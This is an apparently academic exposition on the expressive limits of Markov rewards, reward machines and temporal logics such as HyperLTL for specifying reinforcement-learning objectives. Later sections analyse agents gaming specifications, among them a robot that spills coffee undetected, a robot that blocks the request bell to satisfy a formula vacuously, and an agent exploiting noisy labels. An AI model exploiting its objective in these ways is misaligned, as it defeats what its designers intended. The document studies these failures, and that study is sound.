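A Markov reward cannot express the objective "play rock, paper and scissors equally". According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the possible occupancy measures are exactly the weighted averages of those of the deterministic policies. With one state and three actions, they form a triangle whose corners are "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors", with equal play at the centre. A Markov reward defines a linear function on this triangle, so if the centre is optimal, every other point is too.

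Convex reinforcement learning replaces the linear function with a concave function of the occupancy measure. One example is the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of action i. It is 0 when the agent takes only one action and reaches its maximum, log 3 ≈ 1.10, only when the agent takes all three equally often. Maximum-entropy exploration applies entropy to states instead of actions, so that the agent visits them as evenly as the environment allows. Imitating an expert also fits this form if the agent minimises a suitable distance between its own occupancy measure and the expert's.

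*Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) proves that for some of these objectives no fixed Markov reward has the same optimal policies. Markov rewards that change over time can still train the agent. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) treats the problem as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the rewards. If the objective is to maximize the entropy of the agent's actions, the reward for an action can be the negative natural log of its share of the actions so far. If the agent has played rock 60% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 10%, the rewards are 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30, so scissors is the best next choice.

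A reward machine can also favour equal play, but only for some agents. For example, it can divide the run into blocks of three moves and give a reward of 1 for each block in which all three moves differ. A stationary policy that plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s gets an average reward of 6rps per block, which is highest when all three probabilities are ⅓. But an agent that sees the machine's state can play rock, paper, scissors in a fixed rotation and get a reward of 1 in every block. Under any objective that averages over runs, a random policy's value is an average of the values of deterministic, possibly history-dependent policies, so at least one of these does at least as well.

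The entropy objective has its own flaw if policies can remember the past. A policy that picks one of the three moves at random and repeats it forever also has an entropy of 1.10, but an opponent can predict every move after the first.

Many designers add entropy to a reward for a different reason, to keep the agent exploring during training. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) shows that this entropy bonus is a strictly concave function of the occupancy measure, so the combined objective has a single best occupancy measure. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that with a strictly concave bonus like this one, a problem with limits on expected costs is equivalent to one with a modified reward and no limits. The new problem still includes the bonus, so its objective isn't a Markov reward alone.

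### What dynamic programming can optimise exactly

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, determine which functions of the return distribution dynamic programming can optimise exactly when runs have a fixed length and there is no discounting. Among continuous functions, there are only the mean and the exponential utilities

(1/λ) log E[exp(λG)],

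or functions that rank policies in the same way. A negative λ makes the agent risk-averse.

The proof uses two necessary conditions. The first, a form of the independence axiom, is necessary because the best action in one state must not depend on what happens in others. The second is that adding the same amount to two returns never reverses a preference between them, which is necessary because the agent doesn't remember what it has already earned. The square root violates the second condition. A robot with no coins prefers 1 coin for certain to an even chance of 3 or 0, because the expected square root is 1 for the certain coin and 0.87 for the gamble. If it already has 10 coins, it prefers the gamble, because the expected square root is then 3.32 for the certain coin and 3.38 for the gamble. With λ = −1, the gamble is worth 0.64 coins however many the robot already has, so it always prefers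 the certain coin.

Skalse and Abate's theorem rules out a Markov reward for exponential utilities, but it assumes a fixed discount factor. With λ = −1, the utility of a run can be written as 1 − exp(−G). If the first payment is r and the rest of the run has utility u, the whole run has utility

(1 − exp(−r)) + exp(−r) × u.

This is a Markov reward of 1 − exp(−r) with a discount factor of exp(−r) that varies between transitions. A payment of 1 coin gives a reward of 0.63 and a discount factor of 0.37.

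Marthe and colleagues also show that tracking the entire return distribution in each state does not help dynamic programming optimise more functions. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) expands the set of functions by also adding memory to the state, as a "stock" that records the rewards so far plus a starting amount. If runs have a fixed length and there is no discounting, dynamic programming can then optimise the expectation of any function of the return. It can also optimise CVaR to any accuracy if the designer searches over starting stocks, which correspond to the number c in the formula above.

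The starting stock can also set a target. An agent that minimises its expected distance from zero aims to collect three apples if its stock starts at −3 and two if it starts at −2, so one trained agent can do both tasks. In the video game Pong, a single agent learned to reach various requested scores.

For infinite discounted runs, the guarantee still holds for CVaR and the expected distance from a target, but not for the probability that the return exceeds a threshold. Suppose an agent can end the run with a reward of 1 or wait for a reward of 0, and the objective is a return above 0. Waiting one more step never seems to hurt, because the agent can still end the run later with a positive return, but an agent that always waits gets a return of 0.

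When rewards vary, the stock can take very many values. For such cases, Marthe, Bounan and colleagues approximate the harder objectives with exponential utilities. They compute the best policy for every λ, which is possible because that policy changes at only finitely many values of λ. Each utility gives an upper bound on the probability of a low return, and the method picks the policy with the lowest bound. This policy does not depend on the reward collected so far, so it may fall short of the optimum.

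A limit on an expected value can be enforced without a stock. It is a linear constraint on the occupancy measure, so a linear program can find the best policy that satisfies it.

### Is the objective at fault, or the axiom?

Objectives based on variance, CVaR, minimum success rates, fairness between expected rewards or entropy all violate the independence axiom. Lexicographic preferences satisfy independence but violate continuity. People disagree about whether such a violation is a reason to reject the objective or the axiom.

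The case for independence is strongest when the agent has to carry out its plan. Suppose a robot must succeed with probability at least 0.5, so it tosses a coin and gives up on tails. After tails, its chance of success is 0, and if it applied the same requirement from that moment, it would have to try. To keep to its plan, the robot must still count the successes it would have had after heads.

Some violations also disappear once the designer describes the situation more fully. In rock, paper, scissors, choosing each move with equal probability matters because an opponent may exploit a pattern. In a game against such an opponent, a reward for winning is enough, since choosing the moves with equal probability is the only policy that no opponent can exploit.

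The best-known objection to Harsanyi's use of the axiom is about fairness, and the economist Peter Diamond raised it in 1967. If two people have equal claims to one indivisible good, tossing a coin seems better than giving it to either of them outright. Independence rules out this preference. A defender can answer that receiving the good after a fair draw is a different outcome from receiving it without one. A designer could then record the draw in the state and reward it. But if designers may always redescribe outcomes in this way, the axiom rules out very little.

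A more practical defence of minimum success rates is that a regulator has to approve or reject a robot's policy as a whole, and a rule such as "at most one failure in a thousand runs" is easy to state and check. Miura suggests studying how objectives that break independence relate to the bounded rationality of designers. The regulator may well care about the difference between one failure in a thousand and one in a million, and set a threshold only because it is hard to decide how heavily to penalise each failure.

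## Requirements that no single trace can show to be met

A regulator who judges a policy as a whole may also ask whether the robot's behaviour reveals a secret. In the XOR task, the robot starts in either room with equal probability and stays there. Suppose the room is secret, and an observer outside knows the robot's policy and hears which button it presses. The policies AA and BB reveal nothing about the room, because the robot presses the same button in both. AB reveals the room at the first press, because the robot presses A in the left room and B in the right.

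No LTL or LDLf formula, automaton or other specification that accepts or rejects each trace by itself can express this requirement. Any such specification defines a trace property, and a policy satisfies a trace property exactly when every trace it can produce does. Suppose some trace property P held for exactly the policies that keep the secret.

1. AA keeps the secret, so both of its traces are in P. One of them is t₁, "left room, always A".
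2. BB keeps the secret too, so both of its traces are in P. One of them is t₂, "right room, always B".
3. AB produces only t₁ and t₂. Both are in P, so AB satisfies P, although it reveals the room.

Each of the two traces is harmless by itself. The leak comes from a policy that can produce both of them and no others.

Numerical rewards, even ones that depend on the whole history, cannot rank AA and BB above AB and BA for this robot. The equation that rules out XOR also rules out this ranking.

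### Hyperproperties and HyperLTL

In 2008 Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term "hyperproperty" for a requirement on a set of traces taken together. A trace property is a set of traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) describes hyperproperties as "sets of legal sets of behaviors". The four traces of the deterministic policies above give 2⁴ = 16 trace properties and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 hyperproperties.

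Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, extend LTL to HyperLTL. A HyperLTL formula begins with quantifiers over traces, ∀π ("for every trace π") or ∃π ("for some trace π"). An LTL formula follows, in which every proposition names the trace it refers to. If a means "the robot presses A", the secrecy requirement is

∀π ∀π′ G(a_π ↔ a_π′),

or in words: any two traces have the same presses at every step. AA and BB satisfy it, and AB and BA don't.

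This version also forbids harmless variation, such as choosing buttons by a coin toss that has nothing to do with the room. A weaker version, with ℓ for "left room", allows it:

∀π ∀π′ ∃π″ G((ℓ_π″ ↔ ℓ_π) ∧ (a_π″ ↔ a_π′)).

For each room and each sequence of presses the robot can produce, there is a trace in which the robot is in that room and produces that sequence, so the observer can never rule out either room. But HyperLTL does not account for probabilities, so a robot that presses A with probability 0.99 in the left room and 0.01 in the right one satisfies the weaker formula, even though a single A makes the left room 99% likely.

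Equal treatment has a similar form. Suppose each trace records how a hospital robot treats one patient, with r for "the patient asks for help" and v for "the robot visits". The formula

∀π ∀π′ (G(r_π ↔ r_π′) → G(v_π ↔ v_π′))

requires that patients who ask at the same times get visits at the same times, whatever else distinguishes them. A designer who considers the diagnosis relevant can add it to the condition on the left. The formula is very strict in a random environment, where one slow lift is enough to violate it.

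Two traces can refute the first secrecy formula after finitely many steps. They cannot refute the weaker version, because the trace that seems to be missing may still appear in a later run. A monitor for hyperproperties also has to keep a record of earlier runs. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) describes one that stores every trace seen so far and an automaton state for every combination of traces. For a formula about pairs, the monitor must compare the 1,001st run with each of the previous 1,000.

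### A return that is always possible

Some requirements concern what the robot could do. "A return to base is always possible" doesn't require the robot to return. Branching-time logics, whose formulas can quantify over the paths that start from the current state, express this as

AG EF b,

where b means "at base". On all paths (A), at every step (G), there is some path from there (E) that eventually (F) reaches the base.

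Compare two buildings in which the label shows only whether the robot is at base after each step:

- The first building has a base and a yard. From either place, the robot can stay or go to the other.
- The second building also has a locked yard. The robot can enter it from the base, but the gate then shuts behind it and it has to stay there forever.

The robot can produce every sequence of b and ∅ in both buildings. If it gets locked in, the trace ends in ∅ forever, but a robot in the first building can produce the same trace by choosing to stay in the yard. An LTL formula holds for a building if it is true of all the building's traces, so every LTL formula that holds for one building also holds for the other. AG EF b is true of the first building and false of the second, so no LTL formula is equivalent to it. No HyperLTL formula is equivalent to it either, since the two buildings have the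 same set of traces.

The branching-time logic CTL\* can express AG EF b but not secrecy. Clarkson and colleagues point out that each new path quantifier in CTL\* replaces the path before it, so a formula can't compare two paths. Their second logic, HyperCTL\*, allows quantifiers anywhere in a formula and keeps all the chosen paths available. It expresses the return requirement as ∀π G ∃π′ F b_π′.

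| Logic | Keep the room secret | Always be able to return |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | no | no |
| HyperLTL | yes | no |
| CTL\* | no | yes |
| HyperCTL\* | yes | yes |

### Judging an agent by what it could do

Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, and define a modal reward as a function of the state, the action and the environment's transition probabilities. For example, a modal reward might give −1 for entering any state from which the agent can't reach its starting state.

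In any one environment, an ordinary Markov reward works just as well, because the designer can work out which states to penalize. In the second building, the state to penalize is the locked yard. But if the gate stops locking, that penalty is wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that no single Markov reward ranks policies as the modal reward does for all transition probabilities, unless the modal reward's dependence on those probabilities does not affect the ranking.

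Skalse and Abate object that listing the states by hand is laborious and defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant to work in unknown environments. But if the designer has a complete map of the environment, a short search program can produce the list, so the main difficulty is getting the map.

Modal instructions can also guard against errors in a simulator. An agent trained to avoid unsafe states may walk next to them. If the simulator underestimates how easily the agent slips, the agent is safer avoiding every state from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one.

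Skalse and Abate sketch a learning method for such tasks, but they didn't implement it. The agent learns a second value function that measures the relevant ability. To measure how quickly it could reach an unsafe state, it uses a reward of 1 for entering one and a discount factor of 0.7. It then subtracts this value from its ordinary reward as a penalty. If the agent could enter an unsafe state only once, the penalty is 1 when that takes one step, 0.49 when it takes three and 0.04 when it takes ten. The current policy may never go near an unsafe state, so the agent must learn the second function with a method such as Q-learning, which estimates the highest value that any policy could achieve.

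One proposal for "always be able to return" is to multiply the ordinary reward by a factor that is 0 when return is impossible. This works if rewards are positive. But if the agent receives −1 for every step until its task is done, getting locked in the yard raises that reward to 0, so the agent has a reason to lock itself in.

### What an observer knows

Secrecy can also be stated in terms of knowledge. The logic KLTL adds an operator K to LTL. *Unifying Asynchronous Logics for Hyperproperties* (2024) defines K using the set of propositions each agent can observe. Two finite traces look alike to an agent if they agree on these propositions at every step. The formula K_x φ ("x knows φ") is true at a step if φ is true at that step on every trace of the system that has looked the same to x so far.

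For an observer x who hears only the buttons, the secrecy requirement is

G(¬K_x ℓ ∧ ¬K_x ¬ℓ).

A supervisor may want the opposite, F(K_x ℓ ∨ K_x ¬ℓ), so that anyone who hears the buttons eventually knows where the robot is. AB and BA satisfy this formula and AA and BB don't, so the XOR task is a transparency requirement.

Some requirements that mention knowledge are trace properties. One example is "enter the crossing only if you know it is clear", for a robot that observes its own moves. Suppose that on every trace, the crossing is clear whenever the robot enters. Because the robot observes its own moves, it also enters on any trace that looks the same to it, so the crossing is clear there too. The robot therefore knows that the crossing is clear, and the simpler formula G(enter → clear) is enough to express the requirement.

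Clarkson and colleagues state that HyperLTL can express everything in KLTL, a common logic of knowledge. *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logic* (2014) proves that each logic can express properties that the other cannot, even on finite systems. The results are compatible because Clarkson and colleagues let HyperLTL's trace quantifiers also choose the values of extra propositions freely.

According to Finkbeiner, HyperLTL can't express the requirement that there be a step at which the robot is at the office on every trace. KLTL can express this common deadline as F K_x o, where x is an observer who sees nothing and only counts steps. However, *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) explains that KLTL can't compare two traces at an unlimited number of positions, which HyperLTL can do. HyperQPTL, which adds quantifiers over propositions to HyperLTL, can express everything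 that either logic can.

### What algorithms can decide

Finkbeiner's survey gives the limits for HyperLTL, which depend on how often a formula switches between ∀ and ∃.

- Checking whether a given finite system satisfies a formula is decidable. It takes logarithmic space in the size of the system if there is no switch and polynomial space if there is one. Each further switch adds an exponential.
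- Deciding whether any set of traces satisfies a formula is undecidable in general, even with a single switch from ∀ to ∃.
- Finding a strategy that satisfies a formula is undecidable even for formulas with only ∀. Two such quantifiers can already require that each of several components act only on its own inputs, and coordinating components of this kind is a known undecidable problem. The problem becomes decidable if the designer fixes the states in advance and the algorithm only removes transitions.

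If a formula contains only ∀, one can run copies of the system side by side and check an ordinary LTL formula on the combined trace. Two copies of a system with 1,000 states have a million combined states. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) notes that this approach doesn't seem to work for formulas that mix ∀ and ∃.

### Learning policies for HyperLTL formulas

Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2025), in *HYPRL*, use reinforcement learning to find policies for HyperLTL formulas. In their main example, a firefighter must reach three burning cells on a 3×3 grid while a medic rescues two victims, one of whom is in a burning cell. The two must always stay less than three cells apart, and the medic may enter a burning cell only after the firefighter has been there. The formula begins with ∀τ₁ ∃τ₂, where τ₁ is the firefighter's path and τ₂ the medic's. Their method, HypRL, has three steps:

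1. Replace each ∃ with a function of the earlier ∀ traces. The medic's path becomes a response to the firefighter's.
2. Replace truth values with robustness values, which measure how far a run is from violating or satisfying the formula. For "less than three cells apart", the value at one step is 3 minus the distance. "Always" takes the lowest value over time and "eventually" the highest.
3. Use the robustness of the joint run so far as the reward at each step, and train with a standard algorithm.

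In one test, two agents had to reach separate goals on four maps without colliding. The table shows the results after 1,000 training episodes with the same learning algorithm, CQ-learning. A shield is a separate program that blocks unsafe actions.

| Map | CQ-learning alone | With a shield | With HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 28.0 steps, 0.19 collisions | 17.4 steps, 0 collisions | 7.6 steps, 0.25 collisions |
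| Pentagon | 36.5 steps, 0.28 collisions | 75.2 steps, 0 collisions | 11.9 steps, 0.53 collisions |
| SUNY | 12.0 steps, 0.01 collisions | 11.5 steps, 0 collisions | 12.5 steps, 0 collisions |
| MIT | 41.3 steps, 0.2 collisions | 33.5 steps, 0 collisions | 23.2 steps, 0 collisions |

HypRL's agents were much faster on three maps, but on two of these they collided more often than the agents without protection. However, the collision figures vary widely between runs. When a collision is unacceptable, the shield is the better choice.

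The other results are mixed too. In the 3×3 fire, HypRL's agents rescued the victims in 144 steps, compared with 787 for agents trained with a handcrafted reward. On a 5×5 grid, HypRL's agents took 8,058 steps, while those trained with the handcrafted reward had not rescued the victims within 10,000. But a second handcrafted reward, reported in the paper's appendix, did better than HypRL on the larger grid, with 7,058 steps for the rescue and 31 for the fires, compared with HypRL's 8,058 and 60. In a treasure-diving task, agents trained with the algorithm PPO for 500 episodes needed 13 steps to exceed a treasure value of 1 with HypRL and 199 without it. After 1,000 episodes, they needed 55 steps with HypRL and 6 without it.

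HypRL also learned a form of equal treatment, in which two agents share one resource and their totals must stay within 10 of each other. Each agent used the resource about 40 to 45 times per 100 steps, close to the ideal of 50. The handcrafted rewards left larger gaps between the agents.

Hsu and colleagues state that maximising their reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula, but this isn't true in general. Suppose two agents must stay less than three cells apart. Under one policy, they stay within two cells in 90% of runs and drift 30 cells apart in the rest, for an average robustness of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−27) = −1.8. Under a second policy, they are always four cells apart, for a robustness of −1. The second policy has the higher average reward, even though it never satisfies the formula.

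HypRL also doesn't test whether a single policy keeps a secret. It draws one run from each agent's policy, and the joint run is a single trace of an environment that contains both agents. An ordinary formula about joint traces can therefore express "never three cells apart". Testing secrecy would require two independent runs of the same policy. In the two rooms, the probability that both runs have the same presses is 1 for AA and BB, but ½ for AB and BA, whose runs match only if they start in the same room. Scoring pairs of runs therefore ranks AA and BB above AB and BA, which no score for single runs can do. But HypRL trains a separate policy for each trace variable, and these policies see the joint state. The second robot could look up the first robot's room and press the same button as the first, so the pair would get the highest score even if every press revealed the first robot's room.

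### Comparing probabilities

In random environments, general logics for hyperproperties can compare probabilities under different policies, but checking their formulas is undecidable. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) identifies a useful part of these logics that exact algorithms can handle, which compares the probabilities of reaching certain states. Such a comparison can test whether patients on two wards are equally likely to get a visit. If the robot in the secret room presses only one button per run, it can also test whether the robot is equally likely to press A in both rooms. The robot that presses A with probability 0.99 in one room and 0.01 in the other fails this test.

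These comparisons are manageable because each probability can be computed separately in the original environment once the policy is fixed. Checking that two runs always visit some state at the same steps would require two copies of the environment side by side.

To find out whether some policy is at least as likely to reach a target T₁ as a target T₂, the algorithm gives a reward of 1 for the first visit to T₁ and −1 for the first visit to T₂. It adds a record of the targets visited so far to the state. The expected total reward is the difference between the two probabilities, and standard methods can maximise it. To find out whether some policy makes the two probabilities equal, the algorithm finds the policies with the largest and the smallest difference. If these differences are 0.3 and −0.1, an agent that follows the first policy with probability ¼ and the second with probability ¾ has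 a difference of exactly 0.

Gerlach and colleagues apply this to von Neumann's trick for getting a fair result from a biased coin, which is to toss twice, use the first toss if the two differ, and otherwise start again. Suppose an adversary can set the probability of heads before every toss, anywhere from 0.59 to 0.61. With 0.61 for the first toss of each pair and 0.59 for the second, the result is heads with probability 0.521 instead of 0.5. They use the algorithm to confirm that, whatever the adversary does, the probabilities of the two results never differ by more than 0.1.

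The method extends to events that happen infinitely often. In one example, three processes in a ring pass tokens to their neighbours, and tokens that meet merge into one. The usual requirement is that a single token eventually remains. A ring in which the third process never passes a token on also meets this requirement, but the other two are then left without a token forever. This ring fails the requirement that all three processes have a token infinitely often with equal probability.

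Policies for such requirements may need randomness. An agent that makes a single choice between two targets must toss a fair coin to reach them with equal probability. Policies may also need memory. Suppose a robot in a hall can visit the coffee room, which leads back to the hall, or enter the office and stay there forever, and it must reach the two rooms with equal probability. Without memory, it chooses the coffee room with the same probability p each time it is in the hall, so it gets coffee with probability p. It reaches the office with probability 1 if p is below 1, and never if p = 1, so the two probabilities are never equal. A robot that remembers whether it has had coffee can get coffee first and then go to the office, reaching both with probability 1.

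Asking whether one policy can reach many targets with equal probability is PSPACE-hard in general. The algorithm's running time grows exponentially only with the number of targets, and it is polynomial if the agent can never leave a target. If each target may have its own policy, the question takes only polynomial time, because each target can be reached with any probability between its minimum and maximum, and the algorithm only has to check whether these ranges overlap. Searching only for deterministic policies without memory is no easier in general, and for several kinds of equality it is NP-hard.

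## What a correct specification leaves unsaid about intent

Branching-time logics and logics for hyperproperties let a designer state requirements that LTL can't express. But even if the designer chooses a suitable language and writes the formula correctly, the robot may still do something nobody wanted.

### What stays the same when the environment changes

A formula can preserve some of the designer's intent better than a table of rewards. Littman and colleagues compare a reward function to a program that takes an environment as input and outputs a policy. The same program should work on every input, but designers often have to retune rewards for a new environment, and Abel and colleagues showed that for some pairs of environments, no single reward function suits both.

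In Littman and colleagues' example, an agent must reach a goal without bumping into anything. It has two actions:

- With a₁, the agent bumps once and then always reaches the goal.
- With a₂, it reaches the goal cleanly with probability 1 − p. Otherwise it gets stuck and bumps at every step forever.

Only a₂ can succeed, so it is the right choice for every p below 1. Suppose the goal earns 1, each bump costs r, and γ = 0.8. Bumping forever then costs r(1 + 0.8 + …) = 5r, so a₁ is worth 0.8 − r and a₂ is worth 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr. The penalty that makes a₂ optimal depends on p:

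| Slip probability p | Penalty r needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | more than 0.053 |
| 0.1 | more than 0.16 |
| 0.19 | more than 3.04 |
| 0.2 or higher | no penalty works |

When p is at least 0.2, a₂ leads to at least as many discounted bumps on average as a₁, so raising the penalty doesn't help. The formula (¬b) U g, "no bump until the goal", needs no tuning. Its value is 0 under a₁ and 1 − p under a₂.

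This is partly an argument for using memory. Littman and colleagues explain that their translation of the formula works because it records whether the agent has already bumped. A reward machine that gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal only if there has been no bump also makes a₂ optimal for every p below 1. With discounting, that machine can still favor the wrong behavior in other environments, as the slow lift to the dock showed. By contrast, the same traces satisfy the formula in every environment.

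### Notation and meaning

Abel and Ho use a distinction from linguistics to separate a goal's notation from its meaning. In reinforcement learning, the rewards are the notation and their meaning is the preference between policies that they produce, so a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself.

Very different rewards can therefore have the same meaning. Suppose a designer changes the coffee robot's reward machine to encourage it early. The robot gets an extra 4.5 for its first coffee, loses 0.5 on each later step while the coffee is undelivered, and loses 5 on the step when it delivers the coffee or knocks over the decoration. With γ = 0.9, the discounted extras add up to 0 in every run, so every policy keeps its value. Without the subtractions, the extra reward could change which policy is best. In Abel and Ho's example, a runner who is rewarded for beating yesterday's time, with no penalty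 for slowing down, does best by alternating between slowing down and speeding up.

Formulas written differently can have the same meaning. For example, G ¬d and ¬F d accept the same traces. A correct formula has the meaning its author had in mind, but intent also covers situations that the author never considered or had no labels for.

### Histories with the same labels

A formula's truth value depends only on the trace, so if two histories have the same labels, every formula has the same truth value for both. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) describes labels as the only way a specification can refer to what happens in the environment.

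Suppose the coffee robot can either rush, which always spills the coffee, or carry it carefully, which takes one extra step in the hall. A rushed delivery produces the trace {c}, ∅, {o}, the same as an equally fast delivery without a spill. The reward machine stays in u₁, "coffee fetched", although the cup is empty. The robot's return is 8.1 if it rushes and 7.29 if it is careful, so it learns to arrive with an empty cup. No other formula or reward machine over the same labels can distinguish the spilled delivery from the equally fast one without a spill.

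Adding a proposition x for "the coffee spills" solves this problem:

F(c ∧ X(¬x U (o ∧ ¬x))) ∧ G ¬d.

The robot must now get coffee to the office without spilling it, but the specification still allows it to deliver the coffee cold or to the wrong person. Even giving every state its own label wouldn't remove this limit. If the designer's model records where the cup is but not what is in it, a full cup and an empty one in the same place are the same state.

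Labels can also be wrong. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) describes an agent that must dig up gold and deliver it to a depot, with only an imperfect estimate of which squares contain gold. When the agent treated every dig as independent evidence, it usually exploited the errors by digging repeatedly in the same square. If it gave a worthless square a 30% chance of yielding gold each time, five digs would raise its belief that it had gold to 83%. A method that accounted for the dependence between digs was much more robust.

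*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, 2026) goes further and learns the reward machine from noisy labels. Its agents performed about as well as agents with handcrafted machines. But this method corrects errors in the labels for propositions the designer chose, so the reward machine still can't respond to a spill that no proposition describes.

Software can refine the labels as well. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents a system that narrows a specification when an agent fails to learn it. For example, if a target region contains a trap, the system removes the trap from the region. Every run that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the old one, so refinement can't admit behaviour that the designer wrongly excluded. Refinement also starts only when the success rate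 is too low. A robot that always spills the coffee satisfies the original formula every time, so the system doesn't change the formula.

### Requests that never come

The formula G(r → F o) expresses "whenever asked, deliver", and it is true of any trace without requests. Suppose people make requests by ringing a bell, which the robot can block by standing in front of it, and each trip to the office carries a probability of 0.001 that the robot breaks down for good. If requests keep coming, a robot that tries to answer every request will eventually break down and leave one unanswered, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0. A robot that blocks the bell from the start satisfies the formula with probability 1.

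Verification researchers call this vacuous satisfaction. According to *Regular Vacuity* (2005), a system satisfies a formula vacuously if it would still satisfy the formula with some part replaced by a proposition, whatever truth values that proposition took. For F o, it is enough to try the least favourable replacement, "false", which gives G(r → false), or simply G ¬r. If the system still satisfies the formula, the part about the office made no difference. Otherwise, some run contains a request, and *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* describes methods that produce such a run as an "interesting witness".

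A requirement can be vacuously true even with a deadline. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) points out that "answer every request within ten seconds" is true if no request comes.

Bacchiani adapts the check to learned policies. In a grid world, an agent must reach a goal and avoid holes. If it steps on an activation square, it must later visit a reset square. Two paths reach the goal in eight moves. One visits both the activation and reset squares and the other avoids the activation square, so the reset rule is triggered only on the first path. Both paths have the same success rates and rewards.

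The vacuity score is the share of successful runs that would still succeed if resetting were impossible. A policy that takes the first path in 20% of its runs and the second in the rest scores 0.8. Bacchiani compares this with the lowest score a sufficiently successful policy could have, which is 0 here. The map doesn't force the vacuity, so it comes from what the agent learned.

These checks miss partial blocking. If the robot answers the first request in each run and then blocks the bell, G ¬r is false on every run and the vacuity score is 0. The checks can also raise false alarms when nobody rings because nobody wants coffee. The trace doesn't show whether somebody would have rung if the bell had not been blocked.

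Vacuity also depends on notation. The formulas F o and F o ∨ F(o ∧ c) accept the same traces, but the second is always vacuous, because replacing its second half with "false" doesn't change which traces it accepts. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) shows that the same formula can also change from vacuous to non-vacuous when it is read in a logic with more operators.

### Leaving others able to act

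Software that builds strategies from formulas produces this kind of blocking in practice. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes two robots in a maze of six cells. The first must visit two opposite corners infinitely often, on the assumption that the second keeps visiting the other two corners. The walls force both robots through the middle, so each has to let the other pass.

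A standard synthesis tool found a different solution. The first robot waits for the second to leave its corner, moves into that corner and stays there forever. The second robot can no longer do what the assumption requires, so the assumption is false and the specification, "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee", is true.

Majumdar and colleagues also require that, whatever has happened so far, the second robot can still fulfil its part against the first robot's strategy. No omega-regular formula can replace this requirement, because it is a branching-time one. Their algorithm finds a strategy in which the robots take turns, and its worst-case running time grows no faster than the standard method's. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert likewise build systems that never prevent the environment from meeting an assumption (*Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*).

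For the coffee robot, a similar rule would require that it always remain possible for somebody to ring the bell. The rule would forbid the robot from standing in front of the bell forever, but not from moving it to the roof, where people could still ring it, though they rarely would.

### Worse failures, delays and sacrifices

A robot that delivers coffee but knocks over the decoration violates the coffee formula, and so does a robot that never leaves the hall. The formula doesn't rank these failures. Once the robot has knocked over the decoration, the formula is false whatever the robot does next, so a robot that follows only the formula has no reason to deliver the coffee. *Robustness in the presence of liveness* raises a related problem, which is that a specification with assumptions restricts nothing once the environment has broken them. It argues that a system should still meet its guarantees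 as well as it can, without the designer having to plan for every such case.

The formula F o is true whether the robot arrives after three steps or three million. A deadline of ten steps rules out the long wait, but then arriving on the first step is no better than on the tenth, and arriving on the eleventh is as bad as never arriving.

The formula also doesn't limit what the robot may sacrifice to satisfy it. Suppose one policy succeeds with probability 0.990, and another reaches 0.991 by shoving people aside in the corridor. If no label covers people, the second policy is better by the formula's standard. Requiring only a success rate of at least 0.99 makes the two policies equally good, but it doesn't forbid the shoving.

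Ranked formulas let the designer put safety first. But if every trip carries a one-in-a-billion risk to the decoration, a robot that ranks "never d" above delivery will never leave the hall. Weights and logics with numerical values allow compromises, but the designer has to choose the numbers. Suppose "never d" is worth 10 and delivery is worth 1. A robot that never has an accident but delivers in only half of its runs scores 10.5. One that always delivers but has an accident in 4% of runs scores 10.6, so it counts as better. The designer may not have meant to accept that many accidents. Littman and colleagues see the same difficulty in rewards, where it is hard to put a meaningful number on scuffing a wall.

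### The same behaviour for different reasons

Suppose two robots never enter an alcove that contains a decoration. One learned to avoid the alcove because accidents there ended its rewards. The other learned nothing about the decoration and stays out because the alcove leads nowhere useful. If the robots follow the same policy, they produce the same traces with the same probabilities. They therefore score the same under every formula, reward and hyperproperty.

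The difference may matter if somebody builds a shortcut to the office through the alcove, since the second robot might then use it. A designer can test for this by changing the floor plan, but two robots that behave alike on every plan tested may still differ on one that wasn't tested.

Another possible test is to weaken the specification, train again and see whether the behaviour changes. Bacchiani proves that this can be misleading. Suppose the agent gets a reward exactly when its run satisfies the formula, and the stronger formula implies the weaker one. Any policy that satisfies the stronger formula with probability 1 is then optimal for both. For example, a robot that delivers coffee and never enters the alcove is optimal with or without the clause "never d". If the second training run produces different behaviour, the agent may have learned a different, equally good policy. If it doesn't,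 the clause may still have influenced the first run. Comparing two independent objectives avoids this problem, and in Bacchiani's experiments it detected an influence of the specification on training.

A designer could also add labels for the robot's internal workings, such as "the planner checked the position of the decoration", and write a formula that requires this check before every move. Satisfying the formula would still not show whether the check affected the decision, because a robot could learn to run the check and ignore the result.

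### Is the language at fault, or the model?

Most of these are arguably failures of modelling. The work on vacuity takes this view, treating vacuous satisfaction as a sign of a mistake in the model or the specification. The coffee task supports it, because LTL could express the rule once a proposition for the spill was added. If the model wrongly treats the bell as out of the robot's reach, changing the logic will not correct the error.

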